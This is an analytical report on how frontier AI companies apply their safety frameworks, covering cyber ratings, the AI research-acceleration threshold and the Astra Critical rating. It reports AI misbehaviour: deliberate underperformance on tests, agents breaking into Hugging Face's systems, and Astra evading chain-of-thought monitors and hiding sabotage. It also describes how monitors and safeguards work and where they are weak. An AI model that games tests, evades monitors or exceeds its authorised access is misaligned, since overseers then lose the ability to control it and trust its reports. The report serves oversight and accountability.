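A model might also score badly on purpose. OpenAI's framework calls this "sandbagging" and requires the company either to find a way to draw out the model's real ability or to assume a cautious upper limit. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) also examines, in its biological assessment, whether the model recognises tests and deliberately underperforms. The report spends about twelve pages on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks and seven on cybersecurity. It also assesses the model against Tracked Capability Levels, which Google DeepMind added in April 2026. Outsiders therefore have a much fuller account of the company's testing than they did for Deep Think, although Google still runs the assessment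 process and chooses what to publish.

### Cyber ratings

Companies can test cyber skills more directly than biological ones, because a model can attempt a real attack on a practice network. In July 2025 OpenAI gave ChatGPT agent more than 100 security puzzles, with 12 attempts at each, and found that it did about as well as o3, which OpenAI had retested because it had recently made the puzzles much harder. OpenAI also had models try to break into two practice networks it had built. No model succeeded on its own or with a rough plan, but the agent, o3 and o4-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, could all finish when given part of the solution in code. OpenAI placed ChatGPT agent below its High threshold for cyber skills.

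This negative finding had better support than most of the biological ones because the High threshold describes carrying out attacks from start to finish, which the models had failed to do. However, the practice networks covered only two situations, and OpenAI acknowledged that better tools or more attempts might reveal greater ability.

Google DeepMind's models came closer to the capability threshold. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the first to reach the alert threshold for cyber uplift. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), a comparison of companies' testing, credited Google DeepMind with disclosing its test environment, benchmarks, model baselines and scoring methods. Outsiders could therefore see how the tests worked, but they could not repeat them on the company's private challenges.

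Gemini 3 Pro then solved 11 of the 12 hardest challenges in the main test, up from 6 for the Gemini 2.5 models. It had found an unintended shortcut in two of them, but Google DeepMind's experts cautiously counted both because they thought it could probably have solved them properly. The company had expected this test to become too easy, so it had worked with an outside partner on 13 harder challenges, each simulating a complete attack. Gemini 3 Pro solved none of them, and Google DeepMind concluded that the model had not reached the critical level.

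The new test was a sensible response to saturation, but it cannot fully support that conclusion. The threshold concerns how much a model helps attackers, and Google DeepMind itself says that automating only part of the work can reduce the cost of an attack. A model might save a criminal group weeks of labour but be unable to complete an attack alone, and a score of 0 out of 13 would not show those savings. Google DeepMind's decision may well have been right, but the results were preliminary, and the company published few details of the new challenges.

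*Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, a summary by ConductAtlas, a service that monitors changes to company documents, reports that the next model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, also reached the cyber alert threshold but not the critical level. An alert threshold is meant to give early warning, but when several models in a row cross it, the warning adds little and the outcome depends on the judgment that follows.

OpenAI gave its first High rating in cybersecurity to GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in February 2026. The release led to a dispute over whether the company had applied the safeguards its framework required. High ratings then spread beyond OpenAI's specialist and most powerful models. The *GPT-5.5 Instant* system card describes the first model in the faster Instant series that OpenAI treated as High in both cybersecurity and biology. Under OpenAI's framework, a High rating in cybersecurity, unlike one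 in biology, also requires the company to protect against the model itself acting against its instructions before using it widely inside the company.

With the finding on Astra in September 2026, OpenAI's public cyber ratings had gone from below High to Critical in about 14 months.

### Which way the decisions went

OpenAI's biological rating for ChatGPT agent was the clearest case of a company using its discretion to be stricter. Its framework required safeguards for models that reached the High threshold, and OpenAI applied them even though it could not show that ChatGPT agent had reached it. OpenAI deserves slightly less credit because it had made a less cautious decision about o3 on similar evidence only months before.

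Anthropic was mostly complying with its policy when it activated ASL-3, since the policy already required stronger safeguards when the company could not rule out that a model had crossed the threshold. It went further than the policy required by preparing those safeguards before it had tested Opus 4. Google DeepMind's treatment of Deep Think was consistent with the rule it published three months later.

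These decisions are weaker evidence of how the companies would act if caution were very disruptive. Anthropic had spent months preparing its safeguards, and Google DeepMind's security already met the standard for the critical level, so neither company had to hold its model back to be cautious. A precautionary finding at OpenAI's Critical level could be far more disruptive, because it could oblige the company to halt development. A company that readily adds a filter when in doubt may demand much stronger evidence before it stops work.

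The findings that models had not crossed a threshold do not show a general pattern of loosening. OpenAI had good reasons to put ChatGPT agent below High in cybersecurity, and Google DeepMind had some support for each of its findings on Gemini 3 Pro. The biological finding on Gemini 3 Pro still weakened Google DeepMind's commitment to the public. The safeguards stayed in place, but because the model no longer reached even the alert threshold, the company could later remove them without finding that the model had become less capable.

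## Deciding whether AI is speeding up AI research

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had met its capability threshold for automated AI research. It had concluded several times that year that its models did not meet it, most recently the day before. Anthropic had also redefined the threshold four times since adding it in October 2024, and most of the changes made it harder to meet.

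Anthropic's AI research threshold mostly concerns how fast the company itself is moving, while its biological and cyber thresholds describe what a model can do for an attacker. Anthropic worries that faster AI research could make every other danger in its policy develop very quickly. No set of test questions can measure this speedup, so the company has to work out how fast its models are improving, estimate how fast they would have improved without AI's help, and judge how much of the difference AI caused.

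### The entry-level researcher test

Anthropic's first policy had a threshold for autonomous replication, a model's ability to copy itself and keep running without human help. In October 2024 the company decided that this ability, at the level the policy described, did not warrant ASL-3 safeguards. Version 2.0 loosened the commitment by turning the threshold into a checkpoint that prompted more testing. It also added a threshold for models that could significantly advance AI development.

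Version 2.1 split the new threshold into two levels in March 2025. A model reached the lower level, AI R&D-4, if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. It reached the higher level if it could dramatically accelerate "effective scaling", the combined growth in computing power and algorithmic efficiency. The split let Anthropic set different safeguards for each level without making either one harder to reach.

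Anthropic's main worry at the lower threshold, AI R&D-4, was that a model might sabotage work inside the company. If a model crossed that threshold, Anthropic had to identify the most immediate risks from a model pursuing its own goals and explain how it had reduced them.

In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the AI R&D-4 threshold. It admitted that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It had already promised a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, and it published the Opus 4.6 report with its decision. As with the precautionary decisions in biology, Anthropic did much of the work that crossing the threshold would have required, without finding that the model had crossed it.

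In version 3.0, which took effect two weeks later, Anthropic dropped the entry-level test and instead asked whether AI could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". This was much harder to meet, because a model could replace a junior researcher long before it doubled the pace of a whole field. The timing looks bad, because Anthropic dropped the old test just as it was struggling to show that its models did not meet it.

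Anthropic's policy still addresses sabotage, now through a separate threshold for AI systems that people rely on heavily and that could plausibly carry out sabotage with catastrophic consequences. Anthropic must cover this risk in its Risk Reports. But the policy no longer has an early marker of progress toward automated research. Anthropic concedes in the current version that it may be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds with lighter safeguards, but it has not added any.

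### What doubled progress means

Under version 3.4, Anthropic can meet the threshold through full substitution or "dramatic acceleration". Full substitution means its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. Dramatic acceleration mainly means AI capabilities are improving at twice the normal rate.

Anthropic defines double the rate as two years of normal progress in one year. In its example, a developer in a normal year trains with 3 times as much computing power and makes its algorithms 3 times as efficient, which together are worth 3 × 3 = 9 times as much computing power. A second normal year multiplies this by 9 again, for a total of 81. A developer that doubled its rate of progress would therefore achieve an 81-fold improvement in one year, not an 18-fold (2 × 9) one.

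If AI speeds up research but not the construction of data centres, better algorithms would have to supply most of the extra progress. With computing power still tripling each year, algorithmic efficiency would have to grow 27-fold (81 ÷ 3) in one year, which is three normal years of progress (3 × 3 × 3).

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, extends this reasoning to the researchers themselves. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in its study of Anthropic. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, so she assumes that labour and experimental computing power matter about equally. If that computing power stays fixed, the speed of algorithmic progress rises only with the square root of labour, so tripling the speed takes nine times as much labour. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra estimates that AI must initially make researchers 4 to 9 times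 as productive to double the speed of overall progress. She raises this to about 10 times for late 2026, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner.

Version 3.0 did not make clear whether "doubling" referred to progress or to researchers' productivity. Anthropic specified in version 3.1, in April 2026, that it meant progress. Anthropic called its changes "mostly clarificatory", which is fair if the company had always meant progress. But the new wording set a far higher threshold than the old text did for anyone who had read it as referring to productivity.

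The difference mattered immediately because Anthropic had reported that staff felt about four times as productive with Claude Mythos Preview, a model it announced that month. On the productivity reading, this estimate alone would have far exceeded the threshold. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes the figure, arguing that AI was very unlikely to be as useful as letting every employee work four hours for each hour that passed.

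Other productivity figures are no more reliable. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported an eightfold increase in the lines of code each engineer produced per day, but said this almost certainly overstated the real gain. Anthropic had good reason to base its threshold on progress, although this made the threshold harder to meet.

### Causes and baselines

Besides faster progress, it must be plausible that a substantial part of the doubling comes from automated research or engineering rather than from more staff, more computing power or general productivity. The trend must also seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration if it continues.

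"Plausible" is a low standard of proof for the role of AI, but Anthropic still has to judge what is plausible. In April 2026 it decided that Mythos Preview had not crossed the threshold, with less confidence than for any earlier model. *Overview*, a third-party summary of the system card, reports that capabilities had begun improving 1.86 to 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on the date chosen as the start of the new trend. Most of that range is above 2, but Anthropic did not count the faster progress as crossing the threshold because it attributed the change to advances by human researchers.

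In an outside review in May 2026, METR found that the reasoning on automated research in Anthropic's February Risk Report did not adequately support its conclusion (METR 2026). Anthropic had surveyed staff about how they used its models, but METR considered the results weak evidence about risk because of the small sample, coarse questions and framing. METR also objected that the argument overlooked how much AI could accelerate research before fully automating it.

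In version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, Anthropic decided that the threshold would not be met if AI is helping a great deal but overall progress is steady or slowing. For example, a shortage of chips might mean that a company's models would improve only 3-fold in a year without AI tools, but 9-fold with them, the same as the year before. AI would have doubled the rate of progress the company would otherwise expect, since a 9-fold improvement is two successive 3-fold improvements, but the models would be improving no faster than they used to.

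It explained that the threshold is meant to detect the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems at an ever faster pace. If other factors keep cancelling out AI's contribution, progress may stay steady. This is a reasonable argument about runaway acceleration, but it overlooks the danger that a company that depends on AI for half of its progress may understand its own research less well, even if the overall pace has not changed. The July change made the threshold harder to meet by excluding such a company.

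The current definition compares progress both with the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and with the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. Crediting a burst of progress to human researchers can therefore keep the company below the threshold in two ways. The burst does not count as a crossing, and if it lasts long enough, it also raises the baseline that AI must double in later years.

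Other wording makes the threshold easier to meet. Anthropic need only "observe or expect" doubled progress, so it can act on a forecast. Benchmark scores improve only after the research behind them is done, so if a company waited for evidence from several generations of models, the acceleration could be far advanced by the time it responded. But outsiders cannot easily check an expectation, and a company that does not want to conclude that it has crossed the threshold can lower its forecast.

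### "Less than a factor of 2"

In July, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 5 did not cross the threshold because it was not close to substituting for the company's researchers. The company's 14 August Risk Report covered its models up to 15 July. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Claude was by then writing a "large majority" of the code in Anthropic's products and systems. Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as "low", but *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an outside commentary, noted that the company was less confident in this rating, partly because its best tests had become too easy.

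Anthropic wrote in the public report that leading indicators pointed to an acceleration of "less than a factor of 2". Zinner (2026) adds in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the company was fairly confident that factors other than AI had caused the speedup in 2025. But Anthropic also believed its models had become a key reason the faster pace continued, so it was increasingly hard to attribute the acceleration to people.

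The private version of the report was less reassuring. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate of the acceleration was just under a factor of 2, and that the company thought this more likely to be too high than too low but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97.

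Anthropic's public statement of "less than a factor of 2" was accurate, since the figure was 1.97, but a reader could easily have taken it to mean 1.3 or 1.5. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The ruling is easier to defend than the wording. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low. METR considered it plausible that the models had crossed the threshold, but Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they had not.

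The burden of proof probably decided the outcome. Under version 2 of the policy, Anthropic had to show that a model was far enough below a threshold, which it could hardly have done while it thought a crossing was plausible. Under version 3.4, the threshold is met "if we determine" that the conditions hold, so Anthropic could be in serious doubt and still record the threshold as not crossed. If the older rule had applied to the new definition, Anthropic would probably have had to treat the threshold as crossed, given the August evidence.

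### METR's estimate of the pace

METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, examining internal data and interviewing staff. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026, discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The main public evidence is a trend in AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number.

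According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable choices in the analysis gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. METR judged overall that the pace of progress had about doubled, though it would not have been surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or 3.

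According to AP (2026), the finding was that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's conclusion was narrower and covered only well-specified tasks, which have clear criteria for success. Research also involves choosing problems and judging vague results, and models may be improving more slowly at those.

The cause of the acceleration was easier to settle than its size. METR guessed that AI was responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, but stressed that it was uncertain. It thought other factors had probably contributed to the initial speedup in late 2025. Under the policy, it need only be plausible that AI accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and METR's guess comfortably meets that standard.

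| Published in 2026 | Estimated acceleration | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| April | 1.86 to 4.3 times | Anthropic's capability trend at the release of Mythos Preview |
| August | Less than 2 times | Leading indicators in Anthropic's public Risk Report |
| September | At least 1.5 times | System card for Claude Opus 5.5 |
| November | 1.97 times | METR's calculation from the private August report |
| November | 1.9 times | METR's estimate from Anthropic's own models |
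| November | 1.4 times | METR's estimate with all developers' models included |

The estimates differ partly because they cover different models. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) explains that adding recent models used only inside Anthropic raised the estimate from about 1.7 in an earlier system card to about 1.9. Someone looking only at released models could reasonably have seen one jump at Mythos and no lasting acceleration.

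METR offered two explanations for the lower figure across all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent progress, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. The case for a crossing would be weaker under the first explanation but largely intact under the second.

The measurement's margin of error runs from 1.5 to 2.8, which is too wide to establish whether the pace of progress has doubled. The choice of baseline also adds uncertainty. If AI was already helping noticeably before October 2025, the normal rate without it was slower than METR's baseline, and the true acceleration is larger. If Anthropic had earlier achieved a faster rate over three generations without much AI help, the acceleration that counts under the policy is smaller. Cotra concluded from METR's report and Anthropic's policy that the company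 had already crossed the threshold, which was a reasonable reading but not the only one the public evidence allowed.

### The November determination

Anthropic announced its own conclusion in a prospectus for investors. In the first version, filed on 26 October, it warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November it added that it had previously failed to notice one in time, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. According to *Anthropic Flags RSI Threshold Nearing in S-1A* (Hunt, 2026), the company's position that day was that current models had not reached the threshold but future ones might soon.

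On 10 November, Anthropic wrote that it had determined it met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on observations of current ones. It also removed a sentence stating that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. Zinner, writing two days later, found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

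The previous day, Anthropic had published a system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest model, in which it judged that the model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". METR's evaluation before release partly supports this. METR (2026) thought Mythos 5.2 was a substantial improvement on Claude Fable 5.1 at tasks with checkable answers, but unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research. That is good evidence against full substitution, but it does not address whether progress has doubled.

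Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, objected strongly to the ruling because METR had estimated an acceleration of about 1.9 days earlier. He complained more generally that Anthropic gathers a great deal of data for these decisions and then decides by intuition, although he thought most of the results were good. The two November statements can both be true, since Mythos 5.2 might not cross the threshold while its successors are on course to cross it. But the acceleration test concerns the pace across several generations of models, so ruling on one model at a time is a poor way to apply it. This approach also gave readers of the system card the impression of a clear negative finding when the company was about to reach a positive one.

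In both the filing and the policy, Anthropic uses "we" for whoever makes the determination. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer probably made or approved the decision, as they do with Risk Reports. Anthropic did not explain which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them or when. METR had seen forecasts for a future model but could not share them because of Anthropic's redactions.

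Even so, Anthropic used its discretion cautiously. Most of the recent estimates were just below 2, and the company could have waited for more data. It instead acted on a forecast, as the words "observe or expect" were meant to allow. The company also had other reasons to act. METR had published its findings five days earlier, and a company about to sell shares has a strong incentive to disclose a major risk early, because investors may sue if it does not. Anthropic might not have reached the same conclusion as quickly without the outside study and the stock market listing.

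### What the determination requires

Meeting the threshold does not require Anthropic to stop developing or releasing models. The policy lists plans that the company "will" carry out. Anthropic will pursue ambitious research into protecting its systems from the world's best-resourced attackers. It will reach an "eyes on everything" state, in which it logs all critical AI development work and uses AI to search the logs for security threats and for suspicious behaviour by employees or models. It will assess its models' behaviour systematically, partly by examining their inner workings, and make its staff better at finding ways around its safeguards than all the outsiders in its bug bounty programmes combined.

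The determination makes Anthropic's existing plans more urgent but creates few new duties. Anthropic says in a footnote that its list of promises only summarises commitments made elsewhere. Several come from its Frontier Safety Roadmap, which it describes as a set of public goals and "not hard commitments". Some of the work had also begun before the determination. For example, Anthropic reported in April 2026 that it had launched the ambitious security projects.

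Anthropic recommends much stricter measures for the whole industry. Under these recommendations, a developer at this threshold should be able to argue strongly that even attackers backed by leading states could not use or steal its models to cause a catastrophe, and that its chief executive could not misuse them. The developer should also assume that its models might have manipulated the evidence about their safety. Anthropic will not commit to meeting these standards alone, though its competitor clauses can still require a delay.

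The basis of the determination affects whether Anthropic must obtain an outside review. It must do so for any heavily redacted Risk Report that covers a "highly capable" model, which it defines as one it has concluded crosses the AI research threshold. Anthropic has found that it meets the threshold but has not found that any particular model does. Read strictly, the requirement therefore does not apply until Anthropic makes such a finding about a model, but a broader reading is that it already applies, because the plans for this threshold include Risk Reports with an outside review. The Responsible Scaling Officer would have to resolve the ambiguity, although the Long-Term Benefit Trust could avoid the problem by requesting a review itself.

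As the expected models arrive, Anthropic must also publish an analysis within 30 days if it determines that a model in use inside the company poses significantly greater risks from automated research than any it has analysed publicly. In its next full Risk Report, due by mid-February 2027, the company must discuss whether it believes it has crossed the threshold and whether its safeguards meet its own recommendations for the industry.

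Anthropic wrote in the filing that it was still "evaluating the implications" of its determination. Under version 2 of the policy, Anthropic had promised not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, and crossing the threshold would have directly tested that promise. Anthropic has since separated the threshold from any general duty to stop, so it gives up much less by admitting to a crossing. That may make the company more honest about the evidence, but it also makes the admission less useful as a protection.

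### OpenAI's self-improvement thresholds

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two thresholds for AI self-improvement, High and Critical. A model reaches High if its effect, compared with how OpenAI's researchers worked in 2024, is like giving each of them a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant. OpenAI must then apply stronger security controls. A model reaches Critical if it can fully automate AI research, and OpenAI has promised to halt further development at that point.

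OpenAI's High threshold is closer to Anthropic's old entry-level test than to Anthropic's current threshold, because it concerns help for individual researchers rather than the pace of the whole company. A company in Anthropic's position in mid-2026, with AI writing most of its code, would have struggled to argue that its models had not reached High. But OpenAI doesn't quantify how much help a mid-career engineer provides, so it has plenty of room to decide that its own models fall short.

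OpenAI recognises two signs that a model has reached Critical. One is a research agent better than any human scientist, and the other is a full generation of improvement, such as the step from its reasoning model o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. That could mean a new generation every four weeks. Under Anthropic's arithmetic, a normal year of progress is a 9-fold improvement, so five years of progress in one would be about 59,000-fold, compared with 81-fold if the pace doubled. Even an acceleration at the top of METR's range for Anthropic would be well below the fivefold pace in OpenAI's second sign.

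This measure arguably triggers too late. If a new generation arrived every four weeks and OpenAI waited three months to confirm the trend, it would have built about three more generations before it had to halt. A superhuman research agent could trigger the threshold sooner, but OpenAI would have to recognise it as superhuman, and tests are least reliable when a model knows more than the people marking its work. OpenAI also certifies the result itself, without the outside review requirement that Anthropic attached to its threshold.

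In February 2026, OpenAI gave GPT-5.3-Codex its first High rating for cybersecurity but rated it below High for self-improvement. OpenAI rates each category separately, so finding that Astra had reached Critical for cyber capability did not settle Astra's rating for self-improvement. The two companies' thresholds have opposite weaknesses. Anthropic's can be met earlier and on a forecast, but meeting it has few consequences. OpenAI's Critical threshold would require the company to halt, which gives it a strong reason to want more proof before finding that a model has crossed it.

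## Deciding whether to release, delay or hold back a model

In September 2026 OpenAI released a model it had rated Critical, the highest level in its safety framework. In November Anthropic delayed training a model that its framework allowed it to train. Both companies had to judge whether their safeguards were good enough, and neither framework specifies what counts as good enough.

### The standards for safeguards

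To judge whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, OpenAI staff list the plausible ways a release could cause such harm and choose safeguards against each one. They then decide how to measure whether each safeguard works and set an "efficacy threshold", the result it must achieve. The Safety Advisory Group (SAG) assesses a Safeguards Report that contains the results, the remaining risk and any weaknesses in the evidence.

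OpenAI may therefore have a numerical standard for each safeguard, but it chooses the number itself for each release. The framework sets neither that number nor an acceptable probability of severe harm. Two members of the SAG could agree that safeguards have cut the yearly chance of a disaster that kills thousands of people from 1 in 10 to 1 in 1,000, yet disagree about whether the risk has been sufficiently minimised. Under the framework's wording, one could correctly say that it has, because the risk has fallen by 99%, while the other could correctly say that it hasn't, because one product doesn't justify a 1 in 1,000 chance of mass death.

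Anthropic's standard, "a strong argument", is about the quality of a company's reasoning rather than the amount of risk. It is also the weaker commitment, because Anthropic only recommends it to the industry and can approve a model that doesn't meet it.

Fixed numbers would also have problems, because scores depend on the prompts used in the test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports how often several models refused jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals. GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's previous leading model, refused 59% of the jailbreaks about cyberattacks but only roughly 6% of one set about biology. OpenAI explained that it had built the prompts to defeat earlier models, so those models' low scores were expected and did not reflect ordinary use. A developer could raise its score by choosing easier prompts or by training on similar ones, so a rule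 such as "refuse 95% of jailbreaks" would mean little unless somebody outside the company controlled the test.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026, OpenAI rated GPT-5.3-Codex High for cybersecurity. It wrote in the system card that it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold, but was "activating the associated safeguards". According to Fortune (2026), the protections OpenAI described at the launch were safety training, automated monitoring, advanced capabilities reserved for trusted users, and enforcement informed by intelligence about attackers. These mainly address people who might misuse the model.

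The Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks AI companies' safety policies, objected that a High cyber rating also requires safeguards against misalignment. These guard against harmful behavior by the model itself, such as deceiving its developers, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. The group said OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place before deployment, and accused it of breaking SB 53, California's law on frontier AI. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI said the group had misread the framework but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". OpenAI reads the framework as requiring the extra safeguards only if a model combines High cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as an entire cyberattack, without a human directing it.

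Both readings rest on one table in the framework. One column describes the risk that comes with each capability threshold, and the next lists what OpenAI must do about it. For High cyber capability, the duties include safeguards against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment", with no exception for models that lack autonomy. OpenAI relies on wording in the risk column, where it warns that a model able to get past its technical safeguards could compromise the company's ability to manage every other danger, "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability".

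The Midas Project reads the list of duties as written. OpenAI put other conditions in that list, such as "for external deployment", so it could have put this one there too. OpenAI reads the duty as a response to the risk described beside it. On that reading, a model that cannot act alone for long does not pose the risk, so the duty does not apply.

A second table in the framework gives OpenAI some support. It lists abilities that the company is still studying, each with a "potential response". The response for long-range autonomy is to require a misalignment safeguards report if a model is High or Critical in any category. The other responses mostly describe what OpenAI will do once it has found the ability in question, which suggests that this one also applies only to a model with long-range autonomy, although its wording taken alone would require a report for every High model.

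The Midas Project's reading of the duty is better, because OpenAI's reading treats a condition from an explanation as part of the rule. But the difference may matter less in practice than it appears. OpenAI accepts "lack of autonomous capability" as one argument that a misaligned model could not cause severe harm. Even under the Midas Project's stricter reading, OpenAI could have met the requirement by arguing that GPT-5.3-Codex was not autonomous enough to be dangerous. Staff would have had to put that argument, with evidence, in a Safeguards Report for the SAG to assess.

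That evidence mattered especially for this model because OpenAI was promoting it as able to "take on long-running tasks" involving research and tools. A model that can work for hours on a programming job may still be unable to run a cyberattack unaided, but a reader could fairly ask OpenAI to show that this was true of its model.

OpenAI says it tried to clarify the framework's wording in the safety report it released with the model. It therefore resolved the ambiguity in its own favour, without amending the framework, while launching the product that depended on the answer. Its reading of what must follow a High rating was looser than the plain meaning of the text. In the same release, however, OpenAI applied the threshold for that rating more strictly by rating the model High as a precaution.

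The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* places the GPT-5.3-Codex case under the heading "Evading the rules". The group argues that companies tend to set aside commitments that conflict with releasing a model. The case fits that description only if one accepts the group's reading of the clause.

The argument returned in July 2026, after AI agents in an OpenAI cyber test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Fortune (2026), some experts questioned whether OpenAI had properly implemented the misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal use. OpenAI later acknowledged that it had focused its monitoring on the internal work it considered riskiest and had not covered every run in which models used tools. The incident shows that a model acting outside its instructions within the company was a practical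 danger, but it does not settle what the framework required in February.

### The slowdown over Astra

A few weeks after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI received worrying test results for Astra, a model that it had not yet released and that had played no part in the break-in. On the night of 6 August, it concluded that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cyber capability. A model reaches this threshold if it can either find unknown flaws in many well-protected, critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

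The framework calls for extra safeguards during the development of any model that has reached Critical or that OpenAI forecasts will reach it. OpenAI announced that it was pausing internal work on Astra, except where that work met new, stricter security requirements, and monitoring every use of the model as an agent. It also promised to have government agencies and safety organisations test the model.

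OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gave more detail on 18 August. After the Hugging Face incident, the company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks, often using tools that could also do damage, and receives rewards for good results. OpenAI was still holding back its largest planned run while it did smaller ones to check the models' behaviour and its safeguards.

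The new monitoring system checks the model's internal activity at every token, or fragment of text, and passes suspicious cases to automated investigators. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of the system finding something concerning. If the alert involves a critical security boundary and staff can't show within another 30 minutes that it is false, they are expected to pause the work. Under these targets, a dangerous run could continue for about an hour after detection. OpenAI estimated that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models.

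OpenAI gave up more here than any company did in the precautionary decisions about biology, which mainly required companies to add filters. It stopped valuable training runs and accepted a lasting increase in costs. But it decided for itself when conditions were good enough to resume, and it restarted the large run on 28 August, four days before announcing that Astra had in fact reached Critical.

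### The evidence for a Critical rating

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in the Chrome browser, into working attacks. OpenAI suspected that some of these flaws were in Astra's training data. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw and instead used a different one it had memorized. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 more recently disclosed flaws. It reported that on this test Astra did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol and used two previously unknown flaws.

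The most direct evidence came from attacks on real software in a laboratory. OpenAI's experts gave Astra a goal, the source code and standard tools, but no advice on where to look. After 29 hours it had built a working attack on a browser. The experts then found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the public version's protections, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack. That took another 12 hours. Astra also found, within 12 hours, a way to take full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account.

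Tests by Irregular, an outside security laboratory, had more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

OpenAI used its discretion strictly when it decided that the evidence as a whole was enough for a Critical rating. The first way of reaching the threshold requires attacks on "many hardened real-world critical systems", and OpenAI's experts had demonstrated attacks on one browser and one operating system. A company that wanted to avoid the rating could have argued that this fell short. The rating was less of a setback for OpenAI than it might have been, because the company announced in the same post that Astra's safeguards were good enough for release.

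### What OpenAI accepted as sufficient

OpenAI considered two ways severe harm could occur: an attacker could use Astra, or Astra could take harmful action that nobody had authorised. It relied on several layers of protection and did not present any of them as complete.

| Safeguard | Evidence for it | Known weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Training Astra to refuse | It refused 91.5% of cyber jailbreaks; GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% | Other layers must stop the remaining 8.5% |
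| Filters on requests and answers | Four outside firms found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one | OpenAI's own automated searches found new jailbreaks, which it then addressed |
| Reserving advanced cyber work for approved defenders | Astra completed 2.4% of requests to build a demonstration attack with ordinary access and 92% with approved access | An attacker could take over an approved account |
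| Training Astra to stay within its instructions | It made no attempt to attack surrounding systems in a test based on the Hugging Face incident; GPT-5.6 Sol tried in 56% of cases | Astra may behave better when it recognises a test |
| Monitoring its reasoning and actions | The monitor can pause or end a conversation automatically | Harm can occur before the monitor reacts, and it cannot pause some requests made through OpenAI's programming interface |

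The refusal score shows why such figures are not enough to decide the question. Suppose the filters stop nine out of ten dangerous answers that get past Astra's refusals. Then 0.85% of jailbreaks would succeed (8.5% × 10%), and an attacker who made 100 independent attempts would have a 57% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9915¹⁰⁰). OpenAI could reply that it bans suspicious accounts before they make 100 attempts, and that a serious cyberattack requires many useful answers. Whether that makes the risk sufficiently small depends on how persistent and skilled attackers are, which no laboratory test fully measures.

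The evidence on monitoring was more troubling. OpenAI's monitors read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers or acts, and OpenAI found that Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling what it wrote in that reasoning. When researchers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on tests without being caught, and it sometimes hid acts of sabotage. OpenAI pointed out that these findings came largely from tests in which it had asked Astra to evade monitoring, and that Astra broke security rules less often than its predecessor. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor.

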